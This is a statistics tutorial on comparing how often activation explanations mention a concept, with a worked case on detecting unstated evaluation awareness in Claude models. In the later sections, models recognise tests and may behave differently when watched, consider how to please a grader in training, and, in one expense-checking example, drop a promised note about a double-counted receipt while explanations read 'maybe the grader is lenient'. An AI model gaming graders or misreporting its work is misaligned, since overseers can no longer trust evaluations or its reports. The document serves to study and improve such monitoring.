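If the rule had flagged none of the 50 user transcripts, the textbook formula would give a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. The true rate could easily be higher than that. If it is *r*, the chance of seeing no flags in 50 independent transcripts is (1 − *r*)⁵⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

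r = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

so zero flags out of 50 are still compatible with a true rate of 5.8%, at one-sided 95% confidence. A handy approximation for this limit is 3 divided by the number of transcripts. To bring it down to 1%, a researcher needs about 300 transcripts without a single flag.

Two-sided intervals are a little wider. The table shows how three common methods handle small counts.

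| 95% interval | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook (normal approximation) | 0% to 0% | −1.4% to 9.4% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.1% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 7.1% | 0.5% to 13.7% |

The Wilson interval contains every rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. The interval therefore has a nonzero width even when the observed rate is zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and tends to be wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or a simple Bayesian interval for a single rate. In their simulations, textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 observations.

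When a researcher collects 50 explanations per transcript and none of the 2,500 mention the concept, the upper limit on the mention rate is 0.12% only if the explanations are independent, which the researcher can't check from a sample with no mentions.

### Treating explanations as independent

The most common mistake in this comparison is to count every explanation as a separate observation. Suppose each condition has 50 transcripts with 50 explanations each, and the concept appears in 6% of explanations from tests and 4% of those from users. Treating all 2,500 explanations per condition as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points for the difference, a z of 3.2 and a p-value of about 0.001.

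But the 2-point gap amounts to only 50 extra mentions, and two test transcripts with 25 mentions each would be enough to produce it. If the correlation between explanations from the same transcript is 0.2, the design effect introduced earlier is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The standard error grows by the square root of this, so z falls to

3.2 / √10.8 ≈ 1.0

and the p-value rises to about 0.32. The 95% interval for the difference now runs from −2 to 6 points. The naive result is fragile even if the correlation is much weaker than 0.2, because anything above about 0.036 is enough to push the p-value past 0.05.

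With this design and this correlation, the naive test would also give a false positive about 55% of the time when the true rates were equal.

Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%, which didn't report enough detail to tell. One of his examples has ten measurements on each of two rats. Treating the measurements as 20 independent observations gives a p-value of 0.00000027, while averaging each rat's measurements first gives 0.29.

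Yes/no data can be just as misleading. *Violating the normality assumption may be the lesser of two evils* describes a butterfly that lands on one plant species and lays 50 eggs, then lands on another and lays 50 more. Counting the eggs gives a range of 40% to 60% for its preference for the first species, but counting the two landings gives a range of 1% to 99%.

Language-model evaluations have the same problem when several questions share a passage of text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard errors for three evaluations of Anthropic models, treating related questions as a group. The standard errors grew by a factor of 1.10 on one reading test, 1.88 on a set of maths problems translated into several languages, and 3.05 on another reading test. A researcher needs to calculate the adjustment to know whether it is trivial or large enough to change a conclusion.

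### Tests that keep each transcript whole

The simplest remedy is to give each transcript one number, as the two-by-two table does, so that its explanations aren't counted as separate data points. The number can also be the share of the transcript's explanations that mention the concept. Three standard methods test for a difference while keeping each transcript's explanations together.

A permutation test starts with the difference between the average shares in the two conditions. Software shuffles the condition labels among the 100 transcripts 10,000 times, keeping each explanation with its transcript, and recalculates the difference each time. The p-value is the proportion of differences at least as large as the real one, counting the real labelling as one of the shuffles. For yes/no flags, using every possible shuffle gives the same result as Fisher's exact test.

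A permutation test also makes the limits of a small study obvious. With three transcripts per condition, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the two-sided p-value can't go below 2/20, or 0.1, no matter how many tokens are explained in each transcript.

**Cluster-robust standard errors.** These keep the usual formula for z but change the standard error. For one condition with *n* explanations in total, let *y* be 1 or 0 for each explanation and *ȳ* the mention rate. Miller gives a formula equivalent to

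SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ_transcripts ( Σ_explanations (y − ȳ) )² ]

The inner sum adds the deviations within one transcript before squaring. If the explanations in a transcript tend to all mention the concept or all omit it, their deviations accumulate and the standard error grows, whereas the deviations of unrelated explanations mostly cancel. When every transcript has the same number of explanations, this standard error is almost identical to the ordinary standard error of the 50 transcript shares, so a t-test on those shares gives almost the same result.

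**Mixed-effects logistic regression.** This models the grade of every explanation directly. For explanation *j* in transcript *i*,

log[ P(y_ij = 1) / P(y_ij = 0) ] = β₀ + β₁x_i + u_i

*x* is 1 for test transcripts and 0 for user transcripts, and *u* is the transcript's own tendency to produce mentions, modelled as a draw from a bell curve centred on zero. The test is whether β₁ differs from zero, and e^β₁ is an odds ratio. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses this kind of model with a separate *u* for each prompt, because it ran every prompt several times under different settings.

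A mixed model is useful when transcripts have different numbers of explanations, or to adjust for something like document length, but it is easier to get wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* compares human and AI reviewers twice, once with averages for each paper and once with a mixed model of individual review comments. One contrast had p = 0.046 with the averages and p < 0.001 with the mixed model. The paper attributes the difference to the mixed model's greater statistical power, which may be right. But the model had a term for each reviewed paper and none for each review, so it may have treated comments from the same review as more independent than they were.

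For explanations, a term for each transcript is enough if the transcripts are independent. All three methods should then give broadly similar answers. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows that a random-effects model of evaluation scores reproduces Miller's paired and clustered estimates when there are two models to compare. If the methods disagree sharply, the reason is often a few unusual transcripts, which are worth reading. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for such comparisons and notes that every routine in it is decades old.

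### Transcripts that share a source

Because transcripts from one benchmark may resemble each other, the independent unit is sometimes closer to the benchmark than to the transcript.

How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* argues that repeated measurements on one mouse inflate false positives if the experiment is about mice in general. Similarly, 50 responses to one prompt can support a conclusion about that prompt, but they are a single example of how the model behaves across prompts.

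*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of shared sources in two real evaluations. In the first, a small model answered 100 maths problems. The standard deviation of its score across samples was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74. In the second evaluation, which used software bugs from twelve code repositories, the typical correlation within a repository was only about 0.03.

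Resampling whole sources works well when there are many of them. In the maths evaluation, 95% intervals built this way contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. In the software evaluation, they contained it 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one, because a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ. Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation from earlier data and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For simple accuracy scores, these wider intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time.

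A study that compares one benchmark with one source of user traffic is like an experiment with one treated rat and one control rat. It can show that the two sources differ, but not that they differ because one is a test.

A researcher can also check the whole procedure on data with no real difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model. For mention rates, the researcher could randomly split the user transcripts into two halves, by source, and compare the halves many times with new splits. The test should find a significant difference in about 5% of such splits. If it finds one in 30%, the analysis is treating related observations as independent.

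### One prompt in two versions

Transcripts differ in so many ways that it is often better to use the same prompts in both conditions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when they rewrote evaluation prompts to look more realistic. Each original prompt can then be paired with its rewrite, and we can measure how often the flag changes within a pair.

Suppose there are 50 pairs with these results:

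| | Realistic version flagged | Realistic version not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original flagged | 6 | 11 |
| Original not flagged | 3 | 30 |

The rule flags 17 originals (34%) and 9 realistic versions (18%). In 36 pairs both versions have the same grade, and these pairs give no information about which version gets more flags. McNemar's test uses only the other 14. If realism made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

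z = (11 − 3) / √(11 + 3) ≈ 2.1

which gives a p-value of 0.033. An analysis that ignored the pairing would give 0.068 for the same flags. Pairing helps because some prompts are more likely to draw a flag in any version, and comparing each prompt with itself removes that variation. In this example it cuts the variance of the difference by about a third. The difference is 16 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 30.

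With only 14 informative pairs, a researcher might prefer exact coin-toss probabilities. The exact p-value is 0.057, on the other side of the usual 0.05 threshold. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend against the exact version because it rejects the null hypothesis too rarely. Across 9,595 scenarios with no true difference, its average rejection rate was 2% instead of the nominal 5%. They prefer the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Its rejection rate never exceeded 5%, and it gives a p-value of 0.035 here. The ordinary z version's rejection rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never exceeded 5.4%.

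Whether the p-value is 0.033, 0.035 or 0.057 shouldn't determine what anyone believes about the model. But researchers should choose the test in advance, or they will be tempted to report one that gives a p-value below 0.05.

If each transcript has a share of mentions instead of a flag, the researcher can compare the two versions with a paired permutation test. For every prompt, the researcher subtracts one version's share from the other's. Software then flips the sign of each difference at random, repeats this 10,000 times, and compares the real average difference with the averages after flipping. If the model answered each version several times, the researcher should first average the shares within each version of a prompt, because repeated answers to one prompt don't count as separate prompts.

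### How many transcripts, and how many explanations from each

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For two independent conditions with rates *r_A* and *r_B*, the number of independent observations needed in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ r_A(1 − r_A) + r_B(1 − r_B) ] / (r_A − r_B)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided threshold of 5% and the 0.84 to a power of 80%.

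With flags as the outcome, distinguishing rates of 26% and 4% takes about 38 transcripts per condition, so the 50 in the earlier example were enough. Distinguishing 14% from 4% takes about 125. With only 50, the test would miss that difference more than half the time, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that the rates were equal.

When the outcome is the share of explanations, the researcher can also choose how many explanations to generate per transcript. To tell 6% from 4%, the formula asks for about 1,860 independent explanations per condition. Multiplying by the design effect for a correlation of 0.2 gives these requirements:

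| Explanations per transcript | Transcripts needed per condition | Total explanations per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,860 | 1,860 |
| 5 | 670 | 3,350 |
| 10 | 520 | 5,200 |
| 50 | 400 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 375 | 187,500 |

Increasing the number of explanations per transcript from 50 to 500 multiplies the work by almost ten and reduces the number of transcripts needed by 25. The test needs at least about 372 transcripts, no matter how many explanations each one has. With 50 transcripts per condition and 50 explanations per transcript, the smallest difference the test would detect 80% of the time is about 7 percentage points, from 4% to 11%.

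The best balance depends on costs. If obtaining a transcript costs *C* and explaining one token costs *c*, a standard result from survey sampling puts the most efficient number of explanations per transcript at

m = √[ (C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ ]

where ρ is the correlation within a transcript. If a transcript costs as much as 20 explanations and ρ is 0.2, *m* is about 9. Fifty would make sense only if transcripts were scarce, or if the researcher also needed to catch a concept that appears at a few tokens.

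All of this requires a value for ρ. The two evaluations that Qiu studied show that guessing one is risky, but a small pilot can provide an estimate. In the maths evaluation, pilot data from 15 questions predicted that concentrating the problems on ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured figure on other questions was 3.52. Those are medians over 20 ways of dividing the questions. Individual predictions were off by up to 16%, which is still accurate enough for planning.

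### Searching for whichever concept differs

The tests so far assume that the researcher chose the concept before seeing the data. Often it is more interesting to look for any difference between two sets of explanations. But if a researcher reads a few hundred explanations, notices that "rubric" keeps coming up in one set, and then tests "rubric" on the same explanations, they have in effect tried hundreds of concepts and reported the one that stood out most. With 20 unrelated concepts and no real differences, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

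For single words, the usual search compares log-odds. For each word, the researcher counts the transcripts in each condition whose explanations do and don't contain it. The researcher then adds 0.5 to each of the four counts, so that the log is defined even when a count is zero, and calculates the log of the odds ratio. Counting transcripts instead of occurrences stops one repetitive transcript from dominating the results.

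The ranking should use the log-odds ratio divided by its standard error. Otherwise, words that occur only two or three times fill the top of the list. Suppose "benchmark" appears in 13 of 50 test transcripts and 2 of 50 user transcripts, while "invigilator" appears in 3 and 0. The log-odds ratio is slightly larger for "invigilator", at 2.01 against 1.94. But its standard error is 1.53, compared with 0.72 for "benchmark", so "invigilator" has a z value of 1.3 and "benchmark" has 2.7.

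Words miss themes that explanations express in many ways. A language model can instead read samples from both sets and propose differences in plain English. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) scores a proposed difference by taking one random text from each set and checking how often the description picks out which is which. If the grader breaks ties with a coin toss, the score for a concept that is either present or absent is

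1/2 + (r_A − r_B)/2

Even the 22-point gap in the earlier example would score only 0.61, so a proposal with a modest score can still be useful when the concept is rare.

*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) has GPT-3 propose differences between two sets of texts, based on 25 texts from each. The method picks texts that show the contrast most clearly, because random samples might look too similar for GPT-3 to find a difference. It also limits how much more often any one word can appear on one side, to discourage proposals such as 'uses the word "hey" more often'. For NLA explanations, that limit could hide useful results, since an auditor may want to find a single word like "GPQA". A separate word search would cover this. Because the texts in the prompt are unusually distinctive, auditors have to measure the size of a difference on a random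 sample.

### Controlling false discoveries

A search of this kind produces a list of p-values, and the threshold has to take the length of the list into account. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of concepts tested. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%, but it misses many real differences when the list is long. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false discoveries among the concepts the researcher reports. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

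p_(k) ≤ (k/m) × 0.05

and accepts the first *k* concepts. Suppose ten concepts have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.028, 0.041, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.80. Six are below 0.05. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four of them, because the fifth would have to be at most 0.025, and Bonferroni accepts two.

The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction, which is hard to verify for overlapping themes such as "benchmark", "grading" and "exam". A permutation test doesn't need this assumption. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels across whole transcripts and records the largest z value of any concept on the list after each shuffle. A concept counts as a discovery only if its real z exceeds the recorded value in 95% of the shuffles. Like Bonferroni, this limits the chance of making even one false discovery, but it loses less power when the concepts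 overlap.

A correction for multiple tests works only if the researcher counts every concept they tried. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* applies Benjamini–Hochberg to a set of primary tests and reports its secondary analyses separately, as exploratory, with uncorrected p-values. This is sensible if the primary tests were chosen before anyone saw the results. Interpretability research has no settled practice for correcting for multiple tests. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that many findings in the field rest on small sets of examples, and suggests that statisticians develop multiple-testing methods for studies that screen thousands of neurons.

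### Confirming on held-out transcripts

A cleaner solution is to search in one set of transcripts and test in another. The researcher divides the transcripts before anyone reads the explanations, uses the first part to find a concept, write its definition and tune the grader, and then runs one test on the second part. If the researcher tests only three concepts there, the threshold needs correcting for three tests, even if the search turned up hundreds. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023) does this with two language models. One proposed differences between sentences for which a model of brain activity made bad predictions and sentences for which it made good ones. The other checked each proposal on pairs of sentences from a held-out set.

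The division has to keep related transcripts together. Putting 25 explanations from each transcript in each part would be useless, because anything odd about a transcript would appear in both. Prompts can also overlap between the parts in less obvious ways. Qiu first split the maths templates within each difficulty level and later found that 28 to 37 of the original questions in the pilot data also appeared in the held-out data, in an easier or harder version. Redoing the split by question hardly changed the main predictions, but overlap is a greater risk in a search for unusual concepts, since one strange prompt could both suggest a concept and confirm it.

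Splitting also reduces statistical power. The chance of detecting a difference between 26% and 4% is about 90% with 50 transcripts per condition, but about 63% with 25. It is therefore better to collect new transcripts for the confirmation when possible. This is usually possible for evaluations, because a researcher can run them again with other prompts.

Researchers should also estimate the effect size from the confirmation sample. A concept that ranked first in a long list probably did so partly by luck, so the difference between conditions will tend to shrink in new transcripts even if it is real. A researcher who uses the difference in the first sample to decide how many transcripts to collect for the second will often collect too few.

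## A worked case: counting signs that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested

AI companies test a model before release to learn how it will behave in real use. If the model recognizes a test and behaves differently because of it, the results may be misleading. Researchers can look for remarks like "this seems to be an evaluation" in the model's responses, but a model could recognize a test without writing anything about it.

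Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their NLA to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They varied the conditions in three ways that should make the model more or less likely to suspect a test, and checked whether the counts of these signs changed as predicted. They used this indirect check because nobody can observe the model's real beliefs.

All three comparisons used the any-of-50 rule and the hand-checked grader described earlier. The measured rate is the share of transcripts the rule flags. Applying the rule to one transcript requires generating about 25,000 tokens of explanation. A separate grader read the transcripts themselves to find the stated rate, which is the share in which the model wrote that it might be in a test.

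### Evaluations compared with real use

The first comparison covered 16 evaluations from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Seven tested alignment, including the blackmail scenario and a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The other nine tested capabilities. There were three kinds of control:

- Transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code.
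- Randomly chosen traffic from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.
- Similar traffic that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts, meaning attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

The flagged traffic is the strictest control for the alignment evaluations, because both contain hostile or alarming requests. If the grader were only reacting to such requests, the measured rate would be high in the flagged traffic too.

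The rates were low on all the controls. The measured rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never stated any suspicion. The stated rate was above 5% only on the blackmail evaluation. Anthropic gives these figures in its announcement of the method, apart from the Claude Code count, which is in the full study:

| Transcripts | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 26% |
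| Destructive coding | 16% |
| Claude Code control | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary Claude.ai users | Under 1% |

The model never stated suspicion in the destructive coding test.

The researchers chose a 5% threshold because they took the 4% from Claude Code as an approximate noise floor. But that 4% is 2 of 50, and its exact 95% confidence interval reaches 13.7%, so the real floor could be well above 5%.

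If each evaluation also had 50 transcripts, a rate above 5% would mean at least three flags. If the rule wrongly flagged 4% of transcripts and the model never suspected anything, each evaluation would have a 32% chance of reaching three flags. About 5 of the 16 would do so by chance, and ten or more would do so only about 1% of the time. But at an error rate of 8%, which the control can't rule out, about 12 of the 16 would pass the threshold, so "ten of 16 above 5%" is weaker evidence than it sounds.

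The higher individual rates are more convincing. With 50 transcripts, 26% would be 13 flags, which had a p-value of 0.004 in the earlier worked example. The 16% for destructive coding would be 8 flags, with a p-value of 0.09. A p-value below 0.05 would require at least 10 flags, or 20%. Telling 16% from 4% with 80% power takes about 95 transcripts in each condition.

If all 16 evaluations use the same Claude Code transcripts as a control, any error in that control affects every comparison. If the control had too few flags by chance, every evaluation's flag rate would look too high by comparison. The easiest fix is to enlarge the control. With 20 flags in 500 transcripts, the control's interval would narrow to roughly 2.5% to 6%, and 8 flags in 50 destructive coding transcripts would give a p-value below 0.01.

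The noise floor probably also varies with the type of transcript. Coding sessions seem to produce more flags than ordinary chats, so Claude Code is a better control than user traffic for the two coding evaluations. For the science questions in GPQA, the closest control would be real users who paste in exam questions. The rate for ordinary users was under 1%, so if the rule flagged even one of their transcripts, the sample must have had more than 100.

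The two flagged Claude Code conversations were about designing evaluations, so the explanations may have correctly described the topic even though nobody was testing the model. Excluding such conversations in advance would have left the control with no flags in 48 transcripts, but the interval would still have reached 7.4%.

### Steering the model towards and away from the concept

Evaluations differ from real use in many ways besides being tests, so in the second comparison the researchers kept the evaluation the same and changed the model's activations. They took one prompt that said the model was being tested and a matched prompt that didn't, then subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's at each layer to get a vector. Adding these vectors while the model runs should push it towards the idea of a test, and subtracting them should push it away.

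At a strength of 1, a vector was as long as the average activation in the model's middle layer. The researchers used strengths of 0.1 and −0.1, which an earlier audit had found generally kept the output coherent. They sampled new transcripts from six evaluations. In all six, the measured rate rose when they added the vectors and fell when they subtracted them. The six included MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two question-answering tests on which the model never stated any suspicion.

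This pattern is very unlikely to be luck. If steering had no effect, each of the six possible orders of the three rates would be equally likely in each evaluation (ignoring ties). The predicted order would appear in all six with probability

(1/6)⁶ = 1/46,656

The result shows that the measured rate responds to this direction in activation space, but this may be because the researchers added the vectors at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. If the explained activations still contained the added vector, the verbalizer may only have described what the researchers put there. That would show that the verbalizer can detect the concept of a test, but not that it detects suspicion that arises naturally.

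Steering with random vectors of the same length would show whether the increase is specific to this concept. The same study used such a control in another experiment, where replacing "reward" with "penalty" in explanations changed the model's answers more than random steering did.

The researchers also reanalysed transcripts from the earlier audit, in which Anthropic had steered the model against test awareness at several strengths on nine alignment evaluations. On six of them, the rates of measured and stated awareness were close to zero even without steering, so they had little room to fall. On the other three, both rates fell steadily as the steering got stronger. It is encouraging that the measured rate moved with the stated one, but this evidence comes from only three evaluations.

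*Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the model's system card, reports that the original audit found that steering reduced stated awareness but had little effect on unstated awareness. The findings may differ because the two analyses measured unstated awareness differently.

### More realistic versions of the same prompts

In the third comparison, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use. One GPQA question begins "You have prepared an unknown organic compound" and ends with four lettered options. The rewrite keeps the chemistry the same, but now a user writes, "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized in lab", and asks which of the same four compounds it is.

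They spot-checked that the rewrites kept the original tasks. A separate Claude grader often, but not always, judged the new versions more realistic. They left the system prompts unchanged because these often describe tools that the tasks need. In those evaluations, the model could still see signs of an artificial setting, so a small drop in the measured rate wouldn't necessarily mean that the NLA is insensitive.

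The measured rate was equal or lower for the realistic prompts in all eleven evaluations. This sounds like eleven successes out of eleven, but equal rates are ties. A sign test drops them and asks how often the remaining evaluations would all go the same way if each were a coin toss. The p-value therefore depends on how many evaluations had different rates:

| Evaluations with different rates, all lower for realistic prompts | Two-sided p-value |
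|---|---|
| 11 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0.063 |

With five ties the result would still be below 0.05, but with six it wouldn't.

Ties are common when rates are close to zero, because a rate can't go below zero. If an evaluation has 50 transcripts of each version and a true rate of 1% for both, the two versions will have the same number of flags 47% of the time. The realistic version will therefore be "equal or lower" 73% of the time, even though realism makes no difference. It would be equal or lower in all of eleven such evaluations about 3% of the time, compared with 1 in 2,048 if there were no ties. The researchers say that several of the differences are within noise, given the sample size and these floor effects.

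Applying McNemar's test to individual prompts from all eleven evaluations would use more of the data. Suppose there are 30 pairs in which only one version has a flag, and the original has it in 22 of them. Then

z = (22 − 8) / √30 ≈ 2.6

and the p-value is about 0.01. An evaluation with few flags would add few pairs and have little influence, whereas in the sign test a drop of one flag counts as much as a drop of ten. The researcher would still need to check that the pairs don't come mostly from one evaluation.

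This comparison comes closest of the three to isolating what makes a prompt look like a test. However, the rewrites remove test-like wording from the prompt, so the explanations might mention tests less often even if they only describe the text.

### The blackmail evaluation and the limits of the rates

On the blackmail evaluation, the measured rate was lower than the stated rate, so the rule missed some suspicion that the model had put into words. Sampling too few tokens may be only part of the reason.

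Transcripts in which the model states its suspicion are the closest the study has to known positives, so comparing the two rates puts an upper limit on the rule's sensitivity. For example, if the model states its suspicion in 30% of transcripts and the rule flags 20%, the rule must have missed at least a third of the stated cases. It may have missed more, because some flagged transcripts may contain no such statement. A low measured rate on another evaluation is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't recognize the test.

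Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measured rate goes up and down with the model's suspicion but isn't calibrated. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time, so they advise using the rate only for comparisons.

Comparing two conditions within one evaluation seems safer than comparing different evaluations. In a bug-fixing task, the benchmark's format may be recognizable at many tokens, so a random sample can easily include one of them. In the blackmail scenario, the model may only briefly consider that it is being tested during a long response. A higher measured rate for bug fixing may therefore mean only that the model represented the test at more tokens. The two versions of one GPQA question are more alike in this respect, although a casual prompt could still lead to a shorter response.

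The researchers also considered simply asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. They prefer NLAs because a follow-up question lets the model connect clues it hadn't connected while responding, and because the method depends on the model answering honestly. They expect a verbalizer to make fewer new inferences because it receives one activation instead of the whole transcript. This is plausible but unproven, since a verbalizer can also make inferences. The argument for its honesty is that training rewards it for describing the activation in full, but that reward depends little on whether any particular claim is true.

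### Later measurements in Anthropic's system cards

The month before the NLA study, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, for which its researchers counted mentions differently. They used transcripts from automated audits, in which another AI model plays out scenarios designed to reveal bad behaviour. They removed transcripts whose scenario or system prompt mentioned evaluation or monitoring. In each of the model's turns, they explained one activation, at the colon after the word "Assistant", where the model often stores information about its upcoming response.

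In these audits, 7.6% of turns showed awareness of being evaluated, most of it unstated. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, so the rate could be as high as 17% if the grader counted those too. In real Claude Code sessions, only 7 of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed unstated awareness.

The turns come from 465 Claude Code transcripts, and turns within a transcript aren't independent. Even if each of the seven turns came from a different transcript, they would represent 1.5% of transcripts, with an exact 95% interval from 0.6% to 3.1%. This control puts a much tighter bound on the background rate than 2 of 50 does. Anthropic notes that false signs of awareness might be more common in real situations with higher stakes, which coding sessions mostly don't cover.

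The rate in the same audits also depends a lot on the unit counted. Unstated awareness appeared in about 29% of conversations and in a majority of full investigations, which can each contain several conversations. Some investigations ended with a debriefing that discussed evaluation more openly, which may have raised the rate for investigations. None of these rates can be compared directly with the 26% for SWE-bench Verified, which comes from a different model and uses the any-of-50 rule.

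#### Suspicion of a grader during training

In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 returned to the sample of 50 random tokens, this time to check whether a model in training represents that something will grade its work. A first grader read the explanations. A second grader then decided whether each transcript showed unstated awareness of grading, and whether that awareness was "nominal", meaning the model just registered a grader, or "exploitative", meaning it considered how to please one.

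The researchers compared these counts in four ways:

- **Between training environments.** Both kinds of awareness were more common in coding environments where Anthropic saw a high risk of models exploiting the grader. Exploitative awareness appeared almost only there.
- **Between stages of training.** Awareness increased over training, mainly in the high-risk environments.
- **Between training and real use.** The rate was low in internal deployment transcripts.
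- **Between versions of a prompt.** Making training prompts look more like real use reduced the rate only modestly.

These measurements come from a version of the model that differs in important ways from the final Mythos 5.

The second grader had a summary of the training environment as well as the relevant explanations and context, so it wasn't blind to the comparison. It may have labeled a transcript exploitative more readily if the summary described an environment where exploitation seemed likely.

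This is why the check with a second tool matters. The researchers built probes by contrasting the activations for "The Assistant is writing code:" with those for versions that added, for example, that a grader would assess the code. They applied the probes to the same 50 tokens. Scores were higher in the high-risk environments and, within those, higher for transcripts that the NLA procedure had marked as aware.

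The increase over training could come from a change in the verbalizer's sensitivity, because the target model changes between stages. A separate monitor checked only the model's written reasoning for references to nonexistent instructions. It flagged far fewer transcripts, but the share it flagged also rose over training. Since this monitor doesn't use the verbalizer, its result supports the view that the increase came from the target model.

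#### Three measures of the same awareness

Anthropic measured test awareness in Mythos 5 with NLAs, probes and follow-up questions to the model, and compared the results. All three methods showed high rates in the automated audits. Scenarios built from real Claude Code transcripts produced the least awareness, but still more than real internal use did.

The measures were only weakly correlated with one another. Anthropic suggests that they may capture different aspects of awareness, or that they may be noisy or flawed. Noise alone could explain a weak correlation. If two measures each have a correlation of 0.5 with the model's actual state, and their errors are unrelated, their correlation with each other is

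0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Measures this noisy would often give different results for individual transcripts, but they could still give the same answer about which of two large groups had more awareness. Matching answers about groups don't prove that the measures track the same thing, since all three could respond to some other feature of the audits.

#### Themes without rates

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 used NLAs to look for themes instead of measuring rates. An AI investigator read explanations of transcripts to find cases where the model's internal state seemed to conflict with or go beyond its stated reasoning. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the results. The first theme listed is that the model represented its task as a graded evaluation.

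In one example, the model was checking expenses and noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. Explanations at those tokens included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final output counted the receipt twice and omitted the note.

This list can't show whether such thoughts were more common in Opus 5 than in earlier models. Other monitoring systems had already flagged the transcripts as concerning, most came from an early version of the model, and the investigator was told to look for hidden reasoning. To compare how often these thoughts occur, researchers would need to define them and apply the same grader to a random sample of transcripts from each model.

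## Whether the counts reflect the model's state or only its text

A statistically significant gap between two mention rates may come from differences in the text instead of the model's state. Test transcripts and user transcripts contain different text, and the verbalizer's mistakes depend on the text, so explanations could mention tests more often in one set even if the model represents being tested equally often in both.

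### Unequal background rates

The background rate *f* cancels only if it is the same in both conditions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA's false claims usually follow the theme of the text, so *f* may well differ between conditions. For example, an NLA might falsely mention a benchmark more often when it explains a multiple-choice chemistry question than when it explains a chat about holiday plans.

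In the earlier example, mention rates of 23% and 9.5% came from a concept that was present in 40% of activations in condition A and 10% in condition B. Now suppose the concept is present in 10% of activations in both conditions, and the verbalizer mentions it half the time when it is there (s = 0.5). The only difference is that *f* is 0.2 in A and 0.05 in B:

r_A = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.23

r_B = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.095

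The two rates are the same as before, but now the model is the same in both conditions. With 1,000 independent explanations per condition, z would be about 8 in this example and in the earlier one. Collecting more transcripts would only make the false conclusion look more certain.

Unequal background rates can also hide a real difference. If the concept is present in 30% of activations in A and 10% in B, but *f* is 0.05 in A and 0.15 in B, both mention rates come to 18.5%.

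A researcher doesn't need to know *f* exactly to rule this problem out. When the concept is equally common in both conditions and *s* is the same, the gap is

r_A − r_B = (f_A − f_B)(1 − π)

The right-hand side can't be larger than f_A. So for the background alone to produce a gap of 13.5 points, explanations in condition A would have to mention the concept falsely at least 13.5% of the time. If the researcher can show that f_A is lower than that, the concept must be more common in A.

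One way to get an upper limit on f_A is to explain transcripts that resemble condition A but give the model no reason to represent the concept. For science benchmarks, these could be real conversations in which students paste in exam questions. Some mentions of the concept in these explanations might be correct, because the model might wrongly suspect a test, but that would only make the estimate of f_A too high. The estimate becomes less reliable as the two sets of text become less alike.

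### Two routes from an activation to a mention

A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far. If the model's state differs between two prompts, the prompts must differ too, so comparing prompts can never completely separate the state from the text.

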